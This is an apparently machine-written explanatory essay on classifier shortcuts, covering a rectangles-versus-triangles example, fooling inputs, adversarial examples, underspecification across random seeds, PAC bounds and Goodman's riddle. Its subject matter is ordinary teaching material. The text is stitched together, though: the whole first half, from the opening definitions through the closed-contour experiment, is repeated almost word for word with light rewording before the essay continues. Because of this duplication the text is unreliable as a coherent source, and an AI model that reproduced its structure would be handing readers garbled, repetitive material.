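# Why an accurate classifier may have learned only part of a concept, and how this makes it easy to fool

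## What a classifier learns and what accuracy measures

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that read handwritten digits or look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Most classifiers are built with machine learning. To build a spam filter, for example, engineers collect many messages correctly labeled as spam or ordinary mail, and an algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces the labels, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. The engineers then test the rule on messages that weren't used in the search, and if it gets nearly all of them right, they usually trust it.

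A classifier with a perfect test score may still not deserve trust. It may rely on a few features that happen to separate the classes in the collected examples, and leave out other defining properties of what it is meant to detect. Such a classifier is easy to fool, because an input with those few features can pass without the other properties.

### From labelled examples to a test score

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels, however it works internally. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes decision trees, Bayesian networks and neural networks in this way. In one of its examples, a classifier takes the results of three medical tests, computes the probability that the patient is pregnant, and outputs "yes" if that probability is at least 0.90. Each test has two possible results, so a table with eight rows fully describes what the classifier does. A table could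 in principle describe a picture classifier too, but for black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels it would need 2^10,000 rows, far too many for anyone to check.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs on labelled examples with the correct labels and adjusts the weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this supervised learning when the labels are explicit, as they are when people write them. Nobody tells the network what makes a message spam. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), a founding paper of the mathematical theory of learning, uses this lack of instruction to define learning, saying that a machine has learned a task if it acquired the program for it by any means other than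 explicit programming.

A network with enough weights could memorise its examples, so success on the training data proves little. Researchers therefore usually split the data at random into a training set, which the algorithm can use in any way, and a test set, which they withhold from it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that current methods reach about 99.87 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a well-known collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Researchers regard the problem as essentially solved.

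Freiesleben and Zezulka separate two quantities that such a figure tends to run together. The empirical error is the average error on the particular examples in the test set. The expected error is the average error over the whole population from which those examples came, including all the ones nobody happened to collect. The empirical error is a good estimate of the expected error under three conditions:

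- the test data had no influence on the classifier;
- the test examples are independent draws from one and the same distribution;
- there are enough of them.

When the conditions hold, the estimate can be very good. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on 10,000 test examples. If its expected error rate were ε, the chance of this result would be (1 − ε)^10,000, which drops below 5 per cent once ε exceeds roughly 0.0003. We can therefore reasonably conclude that the classifier will get fewer than about three in ten thousand further examples wrong, if they come *from the same source*.

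The words in italics carry the difficulty. Call the source the training distribution: it yields the training examples, usually the test examples as well, and it yields some inputs often, some rarely and most never. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, writes the error of a learned rule h, measured against the correct labelling f under a distribution D, as

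error(h, f) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

Accuracy is one minus this number, so it doesn't reflect how the classifier treats inputs that D never yields. This limit is deliberate. Servedio explains that a learner might have to see every possible input to rule out rare corner cases, so the theory requires only a rule that is very probably nearly right on inputs from D. This also fits common sense, since an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah may get little use out of that learning in a rain forest. The measurement is sound, but people go wrong when they read a high score as evidence about inputs that D does not yield.

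### Rectangles against triangles

We need a standard for what a classifier should do with those other inputs. In learning theory, as Servedio describes it, a concept is a function that assigns 1 or 0 to every input in a specified set of possible inputs, or equivalently, the subset of inputs assigned 1. Here, the concept is the labelling people intend. The specified set matters as much as the labelling because it normally includes far more inputs than anyone has collected as examples.

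In a hypothetical example, the possible inputs are all black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, and the concept is "rectangle". Every picture that shows a rectangle is labeled 1. All others are labeled 0, including triangles, circles, letters, scribbles and a vast number of pictures that look like static. People still call a drawing a rectangle when there is a speck of dirt beside it, so a rectangle with a speck is also labeled 1.

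A property is a condition that belongs to the definition of a concept. The rectangle has three:

- **C**: the outline is closed;
- **F**: it has four straight sides;
- **R**: every corner is a right angle, meaning that the lines meeting there are perpendicular.

A drawing is a rectangle if it has all three, and dropping any one of them lets in shapes that nobody would call rectangles.

| Drawing | C | F | R | Rectangle? |
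|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Triangle | yes | no | no | no |
| Leaning parallelogram | yes | yes | no | no |
| L-shaped outline with six sides | yes | no | yes | no |
| Four sides that fail to meet at one corner | no | yes | yes | no |
| Square spiral | no | no | yes | no |

Suppose someone trains a network to output 1 for rectangles and 0 for everything else, but every negative example in the collection is a triangle. The training distribution therefore includes none of the other shapes in the table. The network scores 100 per cent on the test set.

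The classifier learned from features, and "feature" is a much broader term than "property". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function from inputs to real numbers. The number of black pixels is a feature, and so is the brightness of the top left corner. R can be a feature too, if the network computes it. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful when it correlates with the label over the distribution. They point out that ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so "a tail" or "ears" has no advantage over an equally predictive pattern that people would never notice.

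A separating feature is one that tells the training classes apart. F separates rectangles from triangles. So does R, since a triangle has at most one right angle, and so does the number of corners, which the definition above does not mention. C does not, because triangles are closed too. A rectangle must be closed just as it must have right angles, but a network gains no accuracy on this collection by checking for a closed outline.

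### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a separating feature that works on the training distribution but fails on other inputs of interest. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-layer network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it dropped to random guessing when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned to tell them apart by location rather than shape. The original test set could not reveal this because its pictures had the same arrangement as the training pictures.

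Location has nothing to do with being a star, but a shortcut can also be a genuine part of the concept. A network that relies on R alone uses a real property of rectangles. It makes no mistakes on rectangles against triangles, but it misclassifies the L-shape and the spiral. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same problem in photographs, where networks rely heavily on surface texture. Texture is a real attribute of an object, and the error is to treat it as the definition and ignore other attributes, such as shape.

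Some papers define shortcuts differently. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines a shortcut as reliance on a correlation between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the task. Its running example is a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds by the water or land in the background. The survey notes that relevance depends on the task, so if the aim were to sort pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. On this definition, a network that checks only right angles takes no shortcut, since right angles are relevant. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature statistically. During training, such a feature adds information about the label beyond what the core features carry, but it adds none once the system is in use. This definition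 suits tasks with noisy core features but not the rectangles, where C, F and R together determine the label and no other feature can add information, even in training.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) states that the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. According to the paper, some researchers define shortcuts by failure on data from a different distribution, some by the lack of a causal link to the label, and some by how easily a small deliberate change to the input disrupts the feature. The first definition suits a classifier that has learned only part of a concept, because failure on different data exposes a missing property whether or not the feature the classifier uses is legitimate.

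### What has the network learned?

A network that never errs in telling rectangles from triangles may check all three properties. It may instead check only for right angles, count corners, or do something with pixel counts that has no name in English. The test score would be the same in each of these cases, and in a great many others. Here, saying that a network has "learned the concept" means only that it correctly labels every input in the stated set, not that it understands the concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) remarks that nobody credits an X-ray classifier with understanding just because it is accurate.

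In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) drew pictures that each contained a main line of three to nine straight segments and some shorter distracting lines. In one class of pictures the main line formed a closed shape, and in the other it stayed open. A network already trained to classify photographs reached 99.95 per cent accuracy after further training on these drawings, while people reached 88 per cent on the same kind of picture.

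## What a classifier learns and what accuracy measures

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that read handwritten digits or look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Most are built with machine learning. To build a spam filter this way, engineers collect many messages correctly labeled as spam or ordinary mail, and an algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces the labels, so nobody writes the rule by hand. The engineers then test the rule on messages that weren't used in the search, and if it labels nearly all of them correctly, they usually trust it.

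Even a classifier with a perfect test score may have learned only part of a concept. It may rely on a few features that happen to separate the classes in the collected examples and ignore other properties that define the concept. Such a classifier is easy to fool, because an input needs only those features to be classified as an example of the concept, even if it lacks the other properties.

### From labelled examples to a test score

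A classifier is a function from inputs to labels, however it works internally. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes decision trees, Bayesian networks and neural networks this way. One of its examples takes the results of three medical tests and outputs whether the patient is pregnant. It computes a probability and outputs "yes" if the probability is at least 0.90. Because three tests with two possible results each allow only eight combinations, a table with eight rows fully describes what this classifier does. Such a table also exists in principle for a classifier of pictures, but a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels can take 2^10,000 forms, too many for anyone to check.

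A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs on labelled examples with the correct labels and adjusts the weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the outputs are from those labels. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls training with explicit, often human-made labels supervised learning. Nobody tells the network what makes a message spam. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, a founding paper of the mathematical theory of learning, Valiant (1984) defines a machine as having learned a task if it acquired the program for it by any means other than explicit programming.

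A network with enough weights could simply memorise its examples, so success on the training data proves little. Researchers therefore usually split the data at random into a training set, which the algorithm may use freely, and a test set, which is withheld from it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that current methods reach about 99.87 per cent on MNIST, a well-known collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Researchers regard the problem as essentially solved.

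Freiesleben and Zezulka separate two quantities that such a figure tends to run together. The empirical error is the average error on the particular examples in the test set. The expected error is the average error over the whole population from which those examples came, including all the ones nobody happened to collect. The empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error under three conditions:

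- the test data had no influence on the classifier;
- the test examples are independent draws from one and the same distribution;
- there are enough of them.

When the conditions hold, the estimate can be very good. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on 10,000 test examples. If its expected error rate were ε, the chance of this result would be (1 − ε)^10,000, which drops below 5 per cent once ε exceeds roughly 0.0003. We can therefore reasonably conclude that the classifier will misclassify fewer than about three in ten thousand further examples from the same source.

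Everything hangs on the source staying the same. Call it the training distribution: it yields the training examples and usually the test examples as well, and it yields some inputs often, some rarely and most never. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, writes the error of a learned rule h, measured against the correct labelling f under a distribution D, as

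error(h, f) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], where x comes from D.

Accuracy is one minus this number. Because it is a frequency, an input that D never yields does not affect it, however badly the classifier handles that input. This is by design. Servedio explains that a learner might have to see every possible input to rule out rare corner cases, so the theory requires only a rule that is very probably nearly right on inputs from D. This also fits common sense, since an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah may get little use out of that learning in a rain forest. The measurement is sound, but people go wrong when they take a high score to describe inputs that D does not yield.

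### Rectangles against triangles

We need a standard for what a classifier should do with those other inputs. In learning theory, as Servedio describes it, a concept is a function that assigns 1 or 0 to every member of a stated set of possible inputs, or equivalently, the subset assigned 1. Here, the concept is the labelling people intend. The stated set matters as much as the labelling because it normally includes far more than the examples anyone has collected.

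In a hypothetical example, the possible inputs are all black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, and the concept is "rectangle". The correct label is 1 for every picture that shows a rectangle and 0 for all the rest, which include triangles, circles, letters, scribbles and a vast number of pictures that look like static. A rectangle with a speck of dirt beside it is still labeled 1, because people would still call it a rectangle.

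A property is a condition that belongs to the definition of a concept. The rectangle has three:

- C: the outline is closed;
- F: it has four straight sides;
- R: every corner is a right angle, meaning that the lines meeting there are perpendicular.

A drawing is a rectangle if it has all three, and dropping any one of them lets in shapes that nobody would call rectangles.

| Drawing | C | F | R | Rectangle? |
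|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Triangle | yes | no | no | no |
| Leaning parallelogram | yes | yes | no | no |
| L-shaped outline with six sides | yes | no | yes | no |
| Four sides that fail to meet at one corner | no | yes | yes | no |
| Square spiral | no | no | yes | no |

Suppose someone trains a network to output 1 for rectangles and 0 for everything else, but every negative example in the collection is a triangle. The training distribution includes none of the other shapes in the table. The network scores 100 per cent on the test set.

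The classifier had features to work with, and a feature is a much looser notion than a property. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function from inputs to real numbers. The number of black pixels is a feature, and so is the brightness of the top left corner. R can be a feature too, if the network computes it. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful when it correlates with the label over the distribution, and they point out that ordinary training rewards nothing else. Training therefore doesn't favor a tail or a pair of ears over an equally predictive pattern that people would never notice.

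A separating feature is one that distinguishes the training classes. For rectangles and triangles, F, R and the number of corners are all separating features. R is one because a triangle has at most one right angle. C is not, because triangles are closed too. A rectangle must have a closed outline just as it must have right angles, but a network gains no accuracy on this collection by checking whether the outline is closed.

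### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a separating feature that works on the training distribution but fails on other inputs of interest. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were put in other places. It had learned where the shapes were and ignored what they looked like. The original test set could not reveal this because its pictures had the same arrangement as the training pictures.

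A shortcut can be unrelated to the concept, as location is to being a star, or it can be part of the concept. A network that relies on R alone uses a real property of rectangles. It makes no mistakes when separating rectangles from triangles, but it misclassifies the L-shape and the spiral. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same problem in networks that rely heavily on surface texture to classify photographs. Texture is a real attribute of an object, and the error is to treat it as the whole definition and ignore other attributes, such as shape.

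*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines shortcuts differently. It first establishes which features are relevant to the task, then defines a shortcut as reliance on a correlation between the label and an irrelevant feature. Its main example is a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds by the water or land in the background. The survey notes that relevance depends on the task, so if the aim were to sort pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird spurious. Under this definition, a network that checks only right angles takes no shortcut, because right angles are relevant.

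*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature statistically, as one that adds information about the label beyond what the core features provide in training, but no longer does so once the system is in use. This definition suits tasks with noisy core features, but not the rectangles, because C, F and R together determine the label and no other feature can add information, even in training.

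Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) state in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. They find that some researchers define shortcuts by failure on data from a different distribution, some by the lack of a causal link to the label, and some by how easily a small deliberate change to the input disrupts the feature. The first criterion fits a classifier that has learned only part of a concept, because failure on different data reveals a missing property whether or not the feature the classifier uses is legitimate.

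### What has the network learned?

A network that never errs in telling rectangles from triangles may check all three properties. It may instead check only for right angles, count corners, or do something with pixel counts that has no name in English. All of these rules, and many others, would give the same test score. Here, saying that a network has "learned the concept" means only that it labels every input in the stated set correctly, not that it understands the concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) remarks that nobody credits an X-ray classifier with understanding just because it is accurate.

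The same question arises in a real experiment on property C. For *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) made drawings that each had one main line of three to nine straight segments and some distracting lines of one or two segments. The main line formed a closed loop in one class of drawings and stayed open in the other. A network already trained to classify photographs reached 99.95 per cent accuracy after further training on these drawings. People reached 88 per cent on drawings of the same kind.

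Funke and colleagues then tested the network on 15 variants without retraining it. It did well on many of them, including curved outlines and outlines with more sides than those it was trained on. But when they changed the width or colour of the lines, its accuracy fell to roughly chance level, while people did as well with white lines as with black ones. A second network, which could use only small patches of 33 by 33 pixels, still got close to 90 per cent. It mostly relied on the loose end of a short segment. The distracting lines had no short segments, so such an end showed that the outline was open, and the network did not need to trace the whole line. The first network apparently did not depend much on this cue, since it did well on a variant that spoiled it, so what it did use remains unclear. Funke and colleagues take its failures as a sign that it did not learn the concept of closedness,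 though they grant that a lack of understanding is hard to prove. On the behavioural standard, the network had not learned the concept if drawings with thicker lines belong to the stated inputs.

### Fooling inputs and adversarial examples

A fooling input is one that the classifier assigns to a class even though it does not fall under the concept. A square spiral, for example, is a single line that winds inward with a right-angled turn at every corner. It never closes and has far more than four sides, but a network that relies on right angles alone will accept it as a rectangle. The term comes from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014). *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* describes "fooling images" that people could not recognise as anything but that networks assigned to familiar classes with over 99 per cent confidence, such as static labelled as a lion.

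An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong even though the correct label hasn't changed. For example, a network might accept a drawing of a rectangle but reject it after someone turns a few background pixels from white to black. The altered drawing is an adversarial example, because people still see a rectangle, with a few specks beside it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this effect in image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change that would most increase a network's error and found changes that people could hardly perceive. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual mathematical form, in which the distance ‖x − x̃‖ between the original x and the altered x̃ is very small.

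An input can be both an adversarial example and a fooling input, such as a triangle with a few altered pixels that the network accepts as a rectangle. The search for an adversarial example normally starts from a real example and stays close to it, whereas a fooling input can lie anywhere in the stated set, however little it resembles the training data. Nguyen and colleagues explain that their search succeeded so often because an image only had to contain features that distinguish a class from the others, not everything typical of that class.

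## Why perfect accuracy leaves the learned rule open

The rectangle example is small enough that we can count exactly how many rules a classifier could have learned. We can write each drawing as three digits for C, F and R, in that order, with 1 if it has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A rectangle is 111 and a triangle is 100. For simplicity, we assume the classifier receives only these three digits. Its rule is then a table of eight rows, each with a yes or a no, as with the three medical tests. There are 2^8 = 256 such tables.

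### Counting the rules that fit

A classifier with perfect accuracy on rectangles and triangles must answer yes for row 111 and no for row 100. The other six of the eight rows can hold either answer, so 2^6 = 64 rules classify every rectangle and triangle correctly. The intended rule, "C and F and R", is one of them, but so are "F", "R", "F or R" and the rule that accepts everything except triangles. Testing more rectangles and triangles wouldn't distinguish these rules, because every example falls in one of the same two rows.

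None of the six other kinds of drawing is a rectangle, so the right answer is no in every open row. Someone who picked one of the 64 rules at random would get three of the six wrong on average, the same as flipping a coin. Similarly, if the true labelling were equally likely to be any of the 64, any learner would get three wrong on average, however clever it was. This is a small case of the No Free Lunch theorems, which state that no learner beats guessing on unseen inputs if every labelling is equally likely. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) traces the difficulty to the fact that deduction alone establishes no link between the data a learner has seen and the data it hasn't, so a prediction about new inputs always needs a further assumption, which researchers call an inductive bias.

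More varied examples also help. A near miss is a negative example that lacks exactly one property of the concept. The rectangle has three kinds of near miss, and adding each kind to the examples determines the label for one more row, which halves the number of rules that fit.

| Examples added | Digits | Correct answer | Rules that still fit | Monotone rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
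| Rectangle and triangle | 111, 100 | yes, no | 64 | 13 |
| Leaning parallelogram | 110 | no | 32 | 5 |
| L-shaped outline with six sides | 101 | no | 16 | 2 |
| Four sides that fail to meet at one corner | 011 | no | 8 | 1 |

Eight rules are consistent with all three near misses, because three rows are still open. The square spiral is in one of them (001), the letter W, with four straight strokes that never close, is in another (010), and the letter Z is in the third (000). The data don't exclude even a peculiar rule that rejects every near miss and accepts the spiral, although the spiral has less in common with a rectangle than the near misses do.

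The last column of the table adds the assumption that the rule is monotone, meaning that adding a property never turns a yes into a no. A monotone rule that fits the data must reject the spiral (001), because accepting it would require accepting 011, which has one more property and is labeled no in the data. Thirteen monotone rules fit rectangles and triangles, among them "F", "R", "F or R" and "at least two of the three". The parallelogram rules out eight of these, and the L-shape rules out three more. The four-sided outline with a gap rules out "F and R", leaving only "C and F and R".

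The same argument works for a concept with any number of properties, n. Every negative input lacks at least one property, and the near miss that lacks only that property has every property the input has. If a monotone rule rejects the near miss, it must also reject the input. One positive example and n near misses therefore determine every row of the table, so with ten properties, 11 examples are enough for all 1,024 rows.

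### From properties to pixels

A picture classifier's table has a row for every possible picture, and even a black-and-white grid of 16 by 16 pixels allows 2^256 of them, or about 10^77. There are 136 ways to choose the first and last column of a filled, upright rectangle and 136 ways to choose its first and last row, so the grid holds 136 × 136 = 18,496 such rectangles, counting single pixels and thin lines. If each picture can also have up to ten stray pixels, there are still fewer than 10^22. If a team labelled all of these and a billion other pictures, those billion others would cover about one in 10^68 of the possible pictures.

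Most of the remaining pictures look like static, and nobody needs a correct answer for any particular one. But they also include the L-shapes, the outlines with gaps, and the static that Nguyen and colleagues' networks labelled so confidently. Near misses also rule out less than they did in the table of properties, where one row covered all parallelograms. On a grid of pixels, each parallelogram has its own row, so a network that rejects one may accept another.

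A short argument covers all such cases. Let D be the training distribution and f the correct labelling, and let h and g be two rules that differ only on inputs that D never yields. If exactly one of the rules makes an error on some input, the rules differ there, so

|error(h, f) − error(g, f)| ≤ Pr[h(x) ≠ g(x)] = 0, where x comes from D.

The rules "R" and "C and F and R" give different answers only on the inputs 001, 011 and 101. A source of rectangles and triangles never produces these inputs, and both rules have an expected error of exactly zero on the inputs it does produce. A larger test set from the same source would estimate both errors more precisely, but it couldn't show which rule a classifier had learned.

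A test set can easily miss rare disagreements between two rules. If the rules disagree on one input in 100,000, their expected error rates differ by at most 0.00001, and a test set of 10,000 examples has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no input on which they disagree.

Noise makes the true rule even harder to identify. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) consider two candidate processes whose outputs differ, in root mean square, by at most ε over the training range, and observations with random noise of size σ. They prove that no procedure using n observations from that range can identify the true process, whichever it is, with a probability above Φ(√n · ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 observations and a difference one thousandth the size of the noise, the limit is 52 per cent, barely better than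 chance. It applies to cross-validation and held-out loss, the usual ways to choose between models. The No Free Lunch theorems assume that any labelling might be true, so they don't apply if the true rule is assumed to be, for example, smooth. Aguilar and colleagues' result can still apply under that assumption, because it needs only two candidates and both can be smooth.

In one experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained two copies of a network on the sine curve between −π and π. The first copy received x as input, and the second received sin x and cos x. Both had an error of about 0.3 per cent on the training range. Between π and 3π, the second copy's error was still 0.3 per cent, but the first copy's rose to 155.9 per cent. The first copy continued the curve wrongly even though the data had no noise and were in principle enough to distinguish the sine curve from a polynomial that closely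 matches it on the training range.

### What a PAC bound promises

Learning theory offers guarantees, but they cover less than people sometimes assume. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) describes a PAC ("probably approximately correct") learner as one that, with probability at least 1 − δ, produces a classifier with an error rate of at most ε. The δ allows for an unlucky draw of training examples, and the ε allows for rare inputs that the sample missed.

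For a finite list H of candidate rules, the proof takes a few lines. A rule with an expected error above ε gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, and m independent examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any bad rule on the list gets all m right is therefore at most |H| e^(−εm). This is no more than δ once

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

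With the 256 rules about drawings and ε = δ = 0.01, roughly 1,015 examples are enough. If those examples are all rectangles and triangles, each of the 64 rules, including "R", has zero error under that distribution, so the theorem holds for all of them. With all possible rules on the 16 by 16 grid, ln |H| is about 0.69 × 2^256, and the bound requires more examples than there are pictures, so it is useful only for a much shorter list of rules.

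PAC guarantees hold "for every distribution D", meaning that the learner succeeds whatever the source of examples is, as long as the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. A rule learned from one source may still fail on another. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of a network trained on photos of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel always happens to be red. The network may have learned to tell cats from dogs, or it may have learned to do so when that pixel is red and to swap the two answers when it is yellow. Both rules fit every training photo, and the classical theorems give no reason to prefer either.

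The standard textbook example of PAC learning also involves rectangles, though in a different role. The inputs are points in the plane, and a point is positive if it lies inside an unknown rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides. The learner draws the tightest such rectangle around the positive points it has seen. This rectangle always lies within the true one, so errors can occur only in the margin between the two. Lecture notes from Tel Aviv University cover the margin with four strips along the true sides, each with probability ε/4. All m sample points miss a given strip with probability (1 − ε/4)^m, which is less than e^(−εm/4). Adding up the four strips gives

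m ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

For ε = δ = 0.001 this is 33,176 examples, a figure that Temple University's *PAC Learning* also lists.

The bound is modest because the learner can propose only rectangles. According to University of Washington notes on the same example, the algorithm is given the class of rules in advance and has to find only the particular one. This restriction can determine the labels of points outside the sample. Suppose the points (0, 0) and (10, 10) are positive. Every upright rectangle that contains both also contains (5, 5), so (5, 5) must be positive. Without the restriction, that conclusion doesn't follow, because a learner that can propose any region could accept only the positive points in its sample. But if the true region were L-shaped, the rectangle learner would wrongly include the notch, and the sample would not reveal the error if none of its points fell there.

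### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for evidence that training can arrive at different rules on different runs when many rules fit the data. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. To detect this, they trained the same model repeatedly on the same data, changing only an arbitrary detail such as the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training like the starting weights. After confirming that the copies had nearly equal test scores, they ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe behaviour that the ordinary test leaves out.

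One set of copies consisted of 50 ResNet-50 networks, a common design for recognising objects, trained on the photo collection ImageNet. On ordinary test photos they averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photos, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photos gave little indication of how accurate it would be on pixelated ones. The pattern was the same for 30 larger networks with more pretraining, which had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photos and 1.9 points on photos with altered contrast.

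The effect appears in both language models and much simpler methods. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times and adapted each version twenty times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models agreed closely with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). But the correlation between a model's gender associations for professions and the real share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In genetics, the team built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each using a different choice among genetic variants that nearly always occur together. The predictors did about equally well on British patients, but their results on other patients varied far more, and their ranking on one group was almost unrelated to their ranking on the other (a correlation of 0.135).

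Their simplest example uses a standard model of epidemics instead of a neural network. In this model, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/T, where β is the rate of transmission and T is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days and a rate of 0.4 with five days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. The two curves start out the same, but the model predicts that the share of the population infected at once will peak at about 30 per cent in the first case and about 15 per cent in the second.

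If a shortcut improves accuracy on the training distribution, every copy should learn it and fail in the same way. So when copies trained on the same data fail differently, the data can't have determined which rule each one learned. Agreement between copies is weaker evidence that the data did determine the rule, because training might produce "R" on every run even though 63 other rules would still fit. Changing the seed reveals only the rules that a given procedure tends to reach, which is why D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative.

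Later work has found larger gaps. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one speech recognition model six times to 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings, changing only the random seed. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the share of words the copies got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a separate set of recordings, it varied by 8.57 points, and the copy that scored best on the audiobooks scored worst there. Expanding the training data to 960 hours, with more varied speech, reduced the seed's influence on differences between groups of speakers. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clear speech increased that influence, so more data alone was not enough to reduce it.

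*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one can prove that no small change to an input would alter a network's decision. Across ten seeds, this figure had a standard deviation of 28.8 per cent and a gap of 83 per cent between best and worst. Accuracy varied far less in earlier work the paper cites, where 50 seeds on ImageNet gave a standard deviation of 0.1 per cent and a gap of 0.5. Two networks in the paper's main case study classify digits with similar accuracy but differ in robustness. Such results complicate claims that one model is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between seeds to a statistical test used in medical imaging, which raises the evidence needed for such a claim.

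### Goodman's riddle

Philosophers met this problem before machine learning researchers did, in Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Suppose that every emerald examined before some future time t is green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are grue as well as green. The same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", yet the two predict different colours for the first emerald examined after t. The mention of a time in its definition is not enough to rule out "grue", because someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would have to mention t to define "green", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. Goodman favoured "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many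 more predictions.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recalls the philosopher W. V. Quine's suggestion that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that were useful to their ancestors. A trained network has no such history. Networks also pick up predictive patterns that people can't see, such as those Ilyas and colleagues studied, and Buckner asks whether some of these might be as good a basis for prediction as the ones people find natural. Researchers are still proposing solutions to Goodman's riddle, including Scorzato (2025) in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*.

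### Could any learner do better?

No learner could work out from rectangles and triangles alone that a rectangle must be closed, and a person who gives the right answer already knew what a rectangle was. The fault therefore lies more with the data and the test than with the network, but a perfect score still doesn't show which rule the network learned. This suggests that improvement can come from better-chosen examples or better assumptions.

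The near misses show the value of choosing examples deliberately, and Aguilar and colleagues prove something similar for curves. Two candidate curves that agree on the training range may diverge just past its edge, and a few observations there can distinguish them when no realistic number inside the range could. Both methods require someone to know where the candidates differ. For example, a person who never thought of closedness as a property would not think to draw an outline with a gap.

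Assumptions can take the place of some examples. The monotone rule did this for the drawings. It also suits medicine, because doctors often know whether a higher measurement should raise or lower a patient's risk. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) uses constraints of this type in a study of a prostate cancer model.

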